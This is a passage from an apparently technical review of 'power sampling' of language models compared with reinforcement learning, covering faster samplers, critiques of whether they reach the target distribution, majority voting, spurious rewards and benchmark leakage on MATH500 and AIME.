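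Sharing a target didn't ensure similar results either. When Tomihari and Sato ran GRPO on the self-reward with β = 0.33, which corresponds to an α of about 4, the model scored 49.9% with plain sampling, about the same as the base model. Their experiments also don't show how much of the distilled model's gain depends on the power distribution, because they didn't train a student on responses sampled at a temperature of 0.25, which were nearly as accurate and would have taken much less compute to generate.

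## Power sampling compared with reinforcement learning

Nobody can draw exact samples from the power distribution of a real language model, so every comparison with RL tests a particular approximation. Later work builds on the comparison Karan and Du published in October 2025, which reported single-attempt accuracy on a par with RL. Other researchers have since made the sampling much faster, and some of them have questioned why it works.

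### Karan and Du's algorithm

The sampler uses Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method for drawing from a distribution when only the ratios between probabilities are known. It keeps a current response, proposes a changed version, and switches to it with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two versions' probabilities under the target distribution. The sum over all possible responses, which would be needed to normalize each probability, cancels out of this ratio.

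1. Extend the response by a block of 192 tokens, sampled from the base model at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and regenerate everything from there to the end of the current block, again at a temperature of 0.25.
3. Accept the new version with the probability given below. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. After ten such attempts, go on to the next block. Stop when the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

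The acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and

(p(new) / p(old))^α × q(old) / q(new)

where α is 4 and q is the probability that step 2 generates a given version. The first factor favours the version that the base model finds likelier. The second corrects for the fact that step 2 proposes some versions more often than others.

The formula simplifies because the temperature of 0.25 is 1/α. At that temperature, the probability of proposing a token is its base probability to the power α, divided by z, the sum of all the tokens' base probabilities, each raised to that power. The powers in the two factors then cancel, leaving the product of z over the new passage divided by the product of z over the old one. The sum z is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability, and small when the probability is spread over many tokens. So the sampler tends to accept a rewrite if the model's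 next-token probabilities are more concentrated along the new passage than along the old one.

The two-token example with one continuation after a and three after b shows how the correction works. At α = 2, 57.1% of responses should start with a, but only 30.8% do under low-temperature sampling. The sampler always accepts a move from b to a, and accepts the reverse move one time in three. If every attempt regenerates from the first token, the share of responses starting with a rises to 45.0% after one attempt, 51.5% after two and 57.1% after ten.

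Ten attempts per block may be far too few for a real response, which has hundreds of tokens. Metropolis–Hastings reaches its target if it runs for long enough, but Karan and Du acknowledge that the time needed can grow exponentially when the starting point or the proposals are poor. They build the response block by block to avoid bad starting points. In their tests, two attempts per block raised accuracy on MATH500 by 3 to 4 points compared with none. Ten attempts raised it by at most another 3 to 4 points, after which it levelled off. Accuracy was highest at α = 4 and changed little above α = 2.

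Each attempt rewrites half of the text so far on average, so the total number of tokens generated grows with the square of the response's length. Karan and Du estimate that the sampler generates (attempts per block × response length) / (4 × block length) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For the average MATH500 response of 679 tokens, this ratio is 8.84. With the same settings, it would be about 85 for a response of 6,500 tokens, which is about the average for the RL model in Zhang and colleagues' AIME experiments.

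Karan and Du point out that running the sampler once over a set of problems generates about as many tokens as one pass of GRPO training with eight responses per problem over a set of the same size. Unlike training, the sampler repeats this work for every new response.

### Accuracy against GRPO

The RL models in the comparison had gone through GRPO on the training problems of the MATH dataset. The table shows pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

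| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base, temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling recovers 87% of GRPO's gain over plain sampling for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but low temperature alone recovers 67%. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the figures are 86% and 54%. Power sampling closes 61% of the gap between low-temperature sampling and GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 70% on Qwen2.5-7B.

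The results on the other two benchmarks are close. Power sampling solved six more of HumanEval's 164 problems than GRPO did, and GRPO answered two more of GPQA's 198 questions correctly. These differences are also hard to interpret because the GRPO model was trained only on mathematics.

Karan and Du also used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests whose responses no program can check. GPT-4-turbo judges whether each response is better than one of its own, and the score is a win rate adjusted for length. Power sampling scored 0.5 to 1.0 points higher than GRPO on all three models tested, but on Phi-3.5-mini it scored slightly lower than low-temperature sampling (17.7 against 18.2). Differences this small are weak evidence about general helpfulness, particularly since the RL models weren't trained for it.

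Power sampling has a clearer advantage when the model gets several attempts. On MATH500, it solved more problems than GRPO at every k above 1, and its pass@k matched the base model's at large k rather than falling below it. Results on GPQA were similar. On HumanEval, GRPO stayed ahead of the base model until k reached 16, though power sampling was generally ahead of both. For that test, Karan and Du lowered α to 1.67 because that value gave slightly better results at small k.

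These curves compare methods at equal numbers of responses, but power sampling uses more computation per response. Sixteen power samples take about as many tokens as 141 ordinary samples, so a user who can check answers might do just as well by drawing more ordinary samples.

Ji and colleagues measured variety more directly by counting repeated answers among eight responses to each of 100 MATH500 problems. The share of duplicates was 83.3% for GRPO, 62.5% for their own power sampler and 58.3% for low temperature. A more accurate model will repeat answers more often, since all correct responses to a problem give the same answer. But GRPO was less than three points more accurate than their sampler on the full benchmark, so most of the difference in repetition must have another cause.

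Karan and Du also found that GRPO's responses clustered at the highest average log-probability per token under the base model, while responses from power sampling were also likely but more spread out. This fits the idea that RL sharpens the base model. However, a reward for correctness would produce the same pattern if correct responses tend to be likely under the base model.

Average response length was 600 tokens for the base model, 671 for GRPO and 679 for power sampling. The power distribution is biased towards short responses, so the increase under power sampling is surprising if the sampler really draws from that distribution. This GRPO run made responses only 12% longer, whereas RL doubled their length in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Matching this run therefore doesn't show that a sampler could match RL that lengthens responses that much.

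### Weak baselines

Some of the most striking results come from comparisons in which RL hardly worked. On Phi-3.5-mini, GRPO raised MATH500 accuracy only from 40.0% to 40.6% and lowered HumanEval accuracy from 21.3% to 13.4%. Power sampling reached 50.8% on MATH500 and 73.2% on HumanEval. Its 59.8-point lead on HumanEval is the largest that Karan and Du report, but low temperature alone beat the same RL model by 45.1 points. The recovery rate on MATH500 would be 1,800%, but it is that high because GRPO gained almost nothing.

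The base scores on HumanEval are also doubtful. Karan and Du give the same base scores for both Qwen models, 32.9% on HumanEval and 27.8% on GPQA, although the models have had different training. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports a base score of 64.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval. If that is right, the GRPO model, at 56.1%, scored lower than the model it started from. The gain from Karan and Du's sampler would also be much smaller, since it was 12 points in Azizi and colleagues' tests and 29 in Karan and Du's. For Phi-3.5-mini, Karan and Du report a base score of 21.3%, and Azizi and colleagues report 51.8%.

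One possible reason is a difference in the prompt or in how the test program extracts code from a response. If so, part of the apparent gain from sharpening may come from more consistent formatting. The MATH500 base scores in the two papers agree, so the mathematics results don't have this problem.

### Faster samplers

Karan and Du's sampler is slow mainly because it has to finish each attempt before starting the next. Researchers have proposed several alternatives that target the same distribution.

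Ji and colleagues' method, Scalable Power Sampling, looks ahead instead of repeatedly rewriting. It estimates the factor by which the power distribution differs from low-temperature sampling. It takes the eight most likely candidates, generates eight trial continuations from each and uses their likelihoods to adjust the candidates' probabilities. The practical version works on blocks instead of single tokens and can cut the continuations short. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the time per problem fell from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. The smallest speed-up they reported was from 0.63 minutes to 0.25, for another model on GPQA.

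Power-SMC, Azizi and colleagues' sampler, uses sequential Monte Carlo and needs neither a reward nor a trained look-ahead network. It generates 64 responses in parallel at a temperature of 0.25 and multiplies each response's weight by z at every token. When a few responses hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops most of the others. At the end, it picks one response at random, with probability proportional to its weight. On MATH500, Power-SMC took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 16 to 28 times for Karan and Du's sampler.

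Power-SMC is faster because a GPU can extend 64 responses almost as quickly as one. But it generates about 64 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, which is more than Karan and Du's method generates for responses of this length. Its speed advantage would probably be smaller on a server that already processes many users' requests together.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, keep the rewriting but limit it to places where the model is uncertain. Their sampler measures the model's uncertainty about each next token and leaves a block unchanged if that uncertainty is never high, as in 56.7% of blocks on HumanEval. In the remaining blocks, it cuts the text just before an uncertain token and tries five new continuations at once. This follows earlier findings that a few decision points largely determine whether a solution succeeds. Guo and colleagues also describe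 a method by Abdulloh (2025) that uses smaller blocks where the model is less certain.

| Sampler | Main change | Largest reported speed-up | MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings (original) | | | 74.8% |
| Scalable Power Sampling | Looks ahead before choosing | Over 10× | 75.8% |
| Power-SMC | Extends and prunes 64 responses in parallel | 17.6× on MATH500 | 76.1% |
| Entropy-guided sampling | Rewrites only at uncertain points | 12.6× | 75.8% |

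The speed-ups aren't comparable across methods because they come from different hardware, software and benchmarks. The accuracies differ by at most 1.3 points, or about seven problems. The four methods might agree this closely because they all sample from roughly the same distribution. They might instead share some simpler mechanism, since the entropy-guided sampler omits part of the acceptance rule and so wouldn't be exact even if it ran forever.

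### Do the samplers reach the power distribution?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the samplers don't get close to the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. They argue that the samplers improve accuracy more simply, by searching for responses to which the base model assigns high probability.

They ran Karan and Du's kind of sampler for 400 attempts and found that, as α increased, it tended to get stuck at likely responses instead of moving among them. They argue that this happens because the powered probabilities outweigh the correction for the proposals, so the sampler accepts almost anything likelier and rejects almost everything else. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Karan and Du's implementation, which draws proposals at a temperature of 1/α, because the correction then cancels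 the powered probabilities exactly. But the sampler can still get stuck, because products of z over hundreds of tokens can differ enormously between two versions, and it then almost never leaves the better one.

The case against Power-SMC is more direct. The effective sample size is a standard measure of how evenly the weights are spread. It is 64 if all 64 responses have equal weight and 1 if a single response has all the weight. With α = 4, Talwar and colleagues saw it fall from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. By the end, the responses descended from only six distinct beginnings. The log-probabilities of the samples also hardly changed as α went from 1.5 to 4, although samples from the true power distribution should become more likely as α rises.

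Azizi and colleagues saw the same problem and reduced it by raising α gradually over the first 100 tokens. This increased the effective sample size at token 64 from 14.5 to 27.5 and accuracy from 74.0% to 76.2%. Keeping more candidates therefore helped, though the gain could come from a wider search rather than closer agreement with the target distribution.

The look-ahead method has a similar weakness. The likelihoods of long continuations can differ by factors of e¹⁰⁰ or more, so the most likely trial continuation dominates any average. Talwar and colleagues conclude that this method also mostly picks the candidate with the most likely continuation.

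### Best-of-n scored by likelihood

If the benefit comes from finding likely responses, best-of-n, which is simpler, should provide it too. Talwar and colleagues tested several versions, all sampling at a temperature of 0.25. Two versions draw complete responses and keep the one with the highest log-probability; one uses the total and the other the average per token. A third generates 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, replaces the rest with copies of the four most likely. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and includes a model they trained to match the power distribution.

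| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Best-of-n, total log-probability | 62.6% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-n, average log-probability | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-n with pruning | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Model trained to match the target | Collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

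The pruning version obtains 92% of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling on Qwen2.5-7B and 80% on Phi-3.5-mini. But this version is nearly the same as Power-SMC, with a fixed rule in place of random copying. On Qwen2.5-7B, choosing among finished responses by average log-probability obtains only 55% of the gain, and choosing by total log-probability does no better than a single low-temperature sample.

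Other groups also found that choosing among complete responses falls short on MATH500. In Azizi and colleagues' tests, selecting the most likely of 64 responses scored 67.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and 71.4% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Power-SMC scored 71.5% and 76.1%. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the most likely of 32 responses scored 65.0% and 68.4% on the same two models. When Azizi and colleagues switched off the copying and dropping of partial responses in Power-SMC, its accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6%.

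These results are consistent with each other if much of the extra benefit comes from dropping unpromising responses partway through, so that the remaining computation goes to better ones. They support the view that precise weights matter little but, at least in mathematics, not the stronger claim that ordinary best-of-n is just as good.

On GPQA, by contrast, selecting by average log-probability beat Power-SMC on all three models, but by less than a percentage point, or about one question. Pruning did worse than a single low-temperature sample every time. The differences between these methods are too small to show much about which is best for science questions.

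The comparison includes neither Karan and Du's original sampler nor an RL model, so it tests their claim only indirectly. It does confirm that the gain is real, because Talwar and colleagues' own Power-SMC run raised Qwen2.5-7B from 39.0% to 70.6%, the same score Karan and Du report for their sampler on that model.

### Training a model to match the target

Talwar and colleagues then asked whether a closer match to the power distribution would give better answers. Their method, Power-RLOO, uses RL with the self-reward to train a model towards that distribution. The trained model always samples at a temperature of 1/α, so training only has to learn the look-ahead factor that low temperature misses. Training raised α from 1.5 to 4 in four stages of 200 steps. The training loss equals the divergence from the target minus an unknown constant, so a falling loss shows that the model is getting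 closer to the target but not how close it is. The samples also became more likely as α increased, as expected.

The results varied between models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the trained model beat every other method, scoring 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, where low temperature scored 35.1%. On Phi-3.5-mini, it scored three points below Power-SMC on MATH500 and about the same as low temperature on GPQA. Talwar and colleagues suggest that sharpening helps when the model is already well suited to the task. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the comparison covers only one training seed and three models.

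On the Qwen2.5-7B base model, training collapsed into very short, useless responses, as expected from the power distribution's bias toward short outputs. Talwar and colleagues argue that the samplers avoid this because they don't converge to that distribution, and that an instruction-tuned model resists it because it has learned how long an answer should be. If they are right, a sampler that came closer to converging could make the base model's responses worse.

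Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the target, so a single collapse doesn't prove the point. But the explanation would account for the normal length of Karan and Du's responses. It would also explain why Tomihari and Sato could train on power samples without a collapse, since their training data came from the same approximate sampler.

With mild sharpening (α = 1.5), the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved more MATH500 problems than the original model when both had many attempts. Stronger sharpening reduced the number it solved. Power-SMC did poorly on this test, but only because Talwar and colleagues took all its attempts from a single run, whose responses are near-copies of each other. When Azizi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and ran Power-SMC separately for each attempt, it solved about 98% of the problems within 16 attempts, while GRPO levelled off near 90%.

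### Majority voting can get worse

In Ji and colleagues' tests, a majority vote over 16 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9% on MATH500, higher than any of the power samplers and slightly higher than a single GRPO response. On Qwen2.5-7B, voting scored 67.0%, lower than power sampling. The natural next step would be to vote over power samples.

*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) shows why this can backfire. Suppose three responses reach the correct answer by different routes, each with probability 10%. One wrong response has probability 15%, and the other 55% is spread over 55 responses that each give a different wrong answer.

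| | Base model | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 30% | 37.2% |
| Leading wrong answer | 15% | 62.7% |
| All other answers | 55% | 0.1% |

A single sample is now more likely to be correct, because sharpening has removed the scattered wrong answers. But a vote over many samples now gives the wrong answer instead of the right one, because sharpening favours the most likely single response over an answer that several different responses reach.

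To test this, Yang and colleagues drew eight ordinary responses to each problem and compared an equal vote with one that weighted each response by the cube of its probability, the weighting needed to turn ordinary samples into power samples with α = 4. They used three recent models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and one problem set each in programming, mathematics and physics. Because free-form programs have no single answer to count, for programming they chose the response most similar to the others. The weighting lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations of model and problem set. The largest drop was from 34.1% to 15.7%, for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics.

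This experiment reweighted existing responses instead of drawing new ones from a power sampler. With a power of 3, a response that is 7.4 times as likely as another gets about 400 times the weight, so the most likely of the eight usually decides the vote alone. In effect, the test compares majority voting with best-of-8 scored by likelihood. The weighted vote still beat a single ordinary response in seven of the nine combinations, as best-of-n would be expected to. Yang and colleagues found that their weighting agreed with repeated runs of Power-SMC on 99.6% of a set of question-answering problems, but they weighted Power-SMC's own responses, so their check doesn't cover reweighted samples from the base model.

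They also found that the effect of a fixed α varies greatly between problems, because the spread of log-probabilities varies. To correct for this, they weighted responses by their rank among the eight and stopped rewarding a response beyond a certain rank. This method beat the equal vote in five of the nine combinations, by at most 1.5 points, and was never more than one point below it. So it seems safest to give likelihood only a small influence on the vote.

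### What survives of the original claim

The accuracy results on mathematics are better supported than the explanation for them. For two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on MATH500, sampling without any reward achieves most of GRPO's gain in single-attempt accuracy and keeps more of the base model's variety. Talwar and colleagues don't dispute this, but their results cast doubt on the idea that the power distribution is the reason. They found that a cruder search for likely text does nearly as well, and that matching the power distribution more closely gives no consistent improvement.

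Results from another model family show how much the recovery rate can vary. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, Ji and colleagues report 36.2% for the base model and 49.2% for the GRPO version. Low temperature recovered 3% of that gain, Karan and Du's sampler 48%, and Scalable Power Sampling 78%. Majority voting, an existing method that ignores likelihood, recovered 77%, about as much as the best power sampler.

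Ji and colleagues also applied their sampler to the GRPO version, where it raised accuracy on MATH500 by only one point, compared with ten on the base model. If RL and power sampling improved accuracy in unrelated ways, their gains should largely add up, so the small increase suggests that they overlap. It doesn't show that they are the same, because a sampler that relies on likelihood can add little once RL has concentrated the model's probability on a few answers.

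None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reward. The RL models gave short responses and had relatively little to gain, and many MATH500 problems are easy enough that the base model's most likely answers are often correct. A stricter test uses harder problems, such as those from AIME, and training runs that differ only in whether they use a task reward.

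## What the task reward adds to sharpening

Mittal and colleagues used one RL procedure and changed only its objective, so some runs rewarded correct answers and others only sharpened the base model. Earlier work on power sampling lacked this comparison. The comparison also included competition problems that the base model usually gets wrong.

### One procedure with four objectives

Each objective can include a reward, a KL penalty of strength β towards a reference distribution, or both. The reference is the base model's distribution p raised to a power α.

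| Objective | Reward | KL reference | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Correct final answer | None | Any policy that is always correct |
| Task reward with sharpened reference | Correct final answer | p^α | p^α × exp(reward/β), rescaled |
| Log-likelihood | log p | None | The base model's most likely response |
| Power distribution | None | p^α | p^α, rescaled |

Mittal and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 500 steps on the MATH training problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 1,000 steps on DeepScaleR, a larger set of mathematics problems, and tested it on AIME and HMMT, two mathematics competitions for school students. All three models were already instruction-tuned, so "base model" here means the instruction-tuned model.

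They also sharpened the base models without training, using power sampling at α = 4 and beam search. Beam search extends several partial responses at once and keeps only the most likely ones, here four. The table shows pass@1 in percent.

| Method | Llama 3B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5 3B, MATH500 | Qwen3 4B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3 4B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3 4B, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, ordinary sampling | 38.2 | 58.3 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
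| Power sampling | 46.3 | 65.8 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
| Beam search | 44.8 | 69.2 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Log-likelihood RL, stopped early | 40.9 | 63.5 | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
| Log-likelihood RL, end of training | 1.9 | 19.6 | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Task-reward RL, end of training | 51.5 | 66.9 | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |

On MATH500, sharpening without training can compete with RL on the task reward. For Qwen2.5-3B, power sampling recovered 87% of RL's gain, and beam search scored higher than the RL model. For Llama, power sampling recovered 61%. On the competition problems, the two methods scored lower than ordinary sampling in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, beam search scored half a point higher on AIME 2024.

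Training on log-likelihood did better on the competition problems than either of those methods, provided it was stopped early enough. On AIME 2024 and HMMT, it produced more than half the gain that training on the task reward did. But choosing when to stop based on accuracy requires problems with known answers, so some information about which answers are right probably influenced these runs too. Each competition also has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points may be noise.

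### Why the sharpened models collapsed

The collapse happened even though optimisation was working. During log-likelihood training of the 4-billion-parameter model, the training reward kept rising while responses became shorter. Accuracy on validation problems rose at first and then fell sharply. The log-likelihood objective has the same bias towards short responses as the power distribution.

To check this explanation, Mittal and colleagues trained the two smaller models on responses of a fixed length. Generation continued past the usual end-of-response marker, and the log-probability covered all the tokens, so stopping early no longer raised the reward. At the end of training, log-likelihood RL scored 60.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 19.6% without the fixed length, and 44.5% with Llama, compared with 1.9%. The task reward reached 65.8% and 50.6% under the same fixed-length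 training. The length bias therefore explains the collapse, but the task reward still scored about six points higher once that bias was removed.

Accuracy also depends on how far the objective sharpens. The next table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 at the end of training for different values of the power α and of β. A smaller β gives the task reward more weight.

| Reference | No task reward | β = 0.01 | β = 0.0001 |
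|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (α = 1) | 29.5 | 36.9 | 45.3 |
| α = 1.25 | 35.2 | 36.3 | 44.2 |
| α = 2 | 22.2 | 31.4 | 44.4 |
| α = 4 | 23.0 | 24.1 | 40.1 |

Mild sharpening with no task reward added 5.7 points, and the model had not collapsed by the end of training, so the gain did not depend on early stopping. On HMMT, accuracy rose from 9.4% to 15.3%, close to the 16.6% that RL reached with the task reward alone. This is the paper's best evidence that sharpening can help on hard problems. But the same run gained less than a point on AIME 2025, and sharpening with higher powers left the model below its starting accuracy on all three competitions.

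The choice of α matters much less when the task reward is heavily weighted, meaning β is small. Suppose a correct solution has a log-probability of −100 and a short wrong response has one of −10. At α = 4, the reference gives the wrong response e³⁶⁰ times the weight of the correct one. In the formula for the optimum, a reward of 1 for being correct multiplies the solution's weight by exp(1/β). At β = 0.01 this factor is e¹⁰⁰, far too small to overcome the reference's bias towards short text, but at β = 0.0001 it is e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is easily enough.

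### Power sampling on longer problems

Zhang and colleagues tested Karan and Du's sampler on Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B, and compared it with GRPO-trained versions of the same models. They kept the sampler's original settings and limited every method to 8,192 tokens. They ran greedy decoding once and averaged the base models' sampling results over eight runs.

| Problems and model | Greedy | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | RL |
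|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH500, power sampling gained 2.4 to 3.5 points, which is 18% to 27% of RL's gain. In Karan and Du's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share was 87%. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, which was sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and was therefore already somewhat sharpened. This can't explain all of it, because Karan and Du's sampler also clearly beat low-temperature sampling.

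Power sampling did not consistently improve results on AIME. It clearly beat ordinary sampling only with the smaller Qwen model on AIME 2025, where it matched greedy decoding. With power sampling, the share of responses with no final answer also rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

These failures could come from the sampler or from the power distribution. A control run by Mittal and colleagues shows that their sampler caused at least some of them. At α = 1, where there is no sharpening, power sampling should score the same as ordinary sampling, but it scored 47.7% against 58.3% for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, and 16.0% against 27.6% for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025. Raising α from 1 to 4 improved accuracy on all three competitions by 1.4 to 8.4 points, which was not enough to close the gap with ordinary sampling. Their finding that power sampling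 does worse than ordinary sampling on hard problems is therefore weak evidence against the power distribution.

Long responses probably also make the sampler more likely to get stuck, as it did for Talwar and colleagues. But a better sampler might not solve the problem. When Mittal and colleagues trained models directly towards the power distribution at α = 4, accuracy was well below the base model's. The target itself may also cause repetition. Once a text has started to repeat itself, each next token is almost certain, so further repetition barely lowers the text's probability, and raising a probability near 1 to the fourth power hardly changes it. The sampler and the target probably both contribute, in proportions that these experiments can't determine.

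### Training on random and incorrect rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that RL can improve a model even when the rewards are useless for telling which answers are right. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on the DeepScaleR problems and changed only the rule for giving a reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| Reward of 1 for | Gain on MATH500 |
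|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common answer among 64 responses from the original model | 27.1 points |
| A common answer that is wrong | 24.1 points |
| The result of a coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 points |

The gain from rewarding responses by coin flip is the most puzzling, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so random rewards raise a response's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule that limits how much one batch of responses can change each token's probability.

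For example, clipping might stop raising a token's probability once it is 20% higher than before. A token that starts at 0.01 can then reach only 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 never hits the limit, since 20% above 0.9 is more than 1. So random updates tend to favour what the model already does, which is a form of sharpening. In runs without clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, and accuracy rose or fell by chance.

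This model's habit of writing Python code happened to be useful, and clipping could strengthen it. Before training, 65% of the model's responses to MATH500 included code, although it could not run the code. Those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%.

Much of this gain is available without training. When Shao and colleagues made every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, about half the gain from correct rewards. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Their companion post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a gain of 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from a prompt unrelated to the task.

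### Training on one example or on confidence

Some experiments keep the correct reward but remove nearly all the data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 copies of a single problem and sampled eight responses to each copy at every step. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems that included this one. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the larger training set.

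One of the problems that worked well asks for a wind speed, and the main step is taking the cube root of 2,048. The model could already do nearly all of it before training, when 57.8% of 128 responses gave 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The answer key said 12.8. So the reward can't have taught the model much mathematics. Wang and colleagues found that a large part of the gain, with one example or with the full set, could come from putting answers into the right format, though some examples produced gains beyond formatting. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the approach and reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improves results in physics, chemistry and biology.

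Other methods sharpen a model through training by rewarding its own confidence instead of using a checker. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy, meaning next-token distributions that concentrate on a few tokens. It reports improvements for Qwen, Mistral and Llama models on mathematics and science questions. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) replaces the task reward in GRPO with self-certainty, a related measure that is higher when the model's next-token predictions are further from giving every token the same probability.

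The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for an entropy reward to help. The base model must already give good solutions a useful share of its probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems in question. The second condition is close to the covariance condition for the power distribution. According to the survey, continued training can also make a model overconfident and degrade its reasoning, much as log-likelihood training did in Mittal and colleagues' work.

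Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with no reward, only a term that raises entropy and so makes the model less confident. Its accuracy on MATH500 still rose by 27.4 points, which doesn't fit the idea that confidence itself helps. If raising and lowering confidence can both produce large gains on the same kind of test, some of the improvement probably has a simpler cause, such as better formatting.

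### Weak baselines and leaked problems

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers, including those on spurious rewards and one-example training and three on confidence rewards. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores than the official Qwen results or standardised tests gave for the same models. In quite a few cases, the model scored lower after RL than the starting model did when measured properly. Chandak and colleagues conclude that better prompts, sampling temperatures, length limits and answer extraction could have produced the reported gains without changing any weights.

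This objection weakens the claim that RL improved the models' reasoning, but it supports the view that sampling could replace much of what such RL does. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 71% on MATH500 after RL with random rewards. In Karan and Du's tests, the same model scored 69% when only the sampling temperature was lowered. The setups differed, so the close match may be partly coincidence.

Most of the evidence that spurious rewards can improve a model also comes from one family of models. Shao and colleagues found that these rewards nearly always failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. They also tried one-example training on other families, mostly without success, although Wang and colleagues report that it worked for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

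The Qwen models' training data may have included MATH500. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases, and its continuation contained the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model reproduced none.

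Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which can't have leaked into its earlier training data. Correct rewards steadily improved accuracy on new expressions. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that spurious rewards succeed because the model has memorised problems, not because it is strong at mathematics in general.

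The audit is strong evidence of leakage, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't fully isolate its effect, because long calculations with decimals differ from competition problems in more than novelty. Writing code that the model can't run, for example, may help it organise a geometry problem but not divide large numbers. The AIME results from Shao and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they compare two years of similar problems. On AIME 2024, training with random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, and training with correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Exposure to the older problems is a natural explanation for the difference between the two years.

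Leakage could also inflate the results of power sampling, because a memorised solution has a high probability under the model. But leakage can't be the only reason power sampling works. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained eight points on MATH500 from power sampling, and the related Llama-3.1-8B showed little sign of having memorised those problems.

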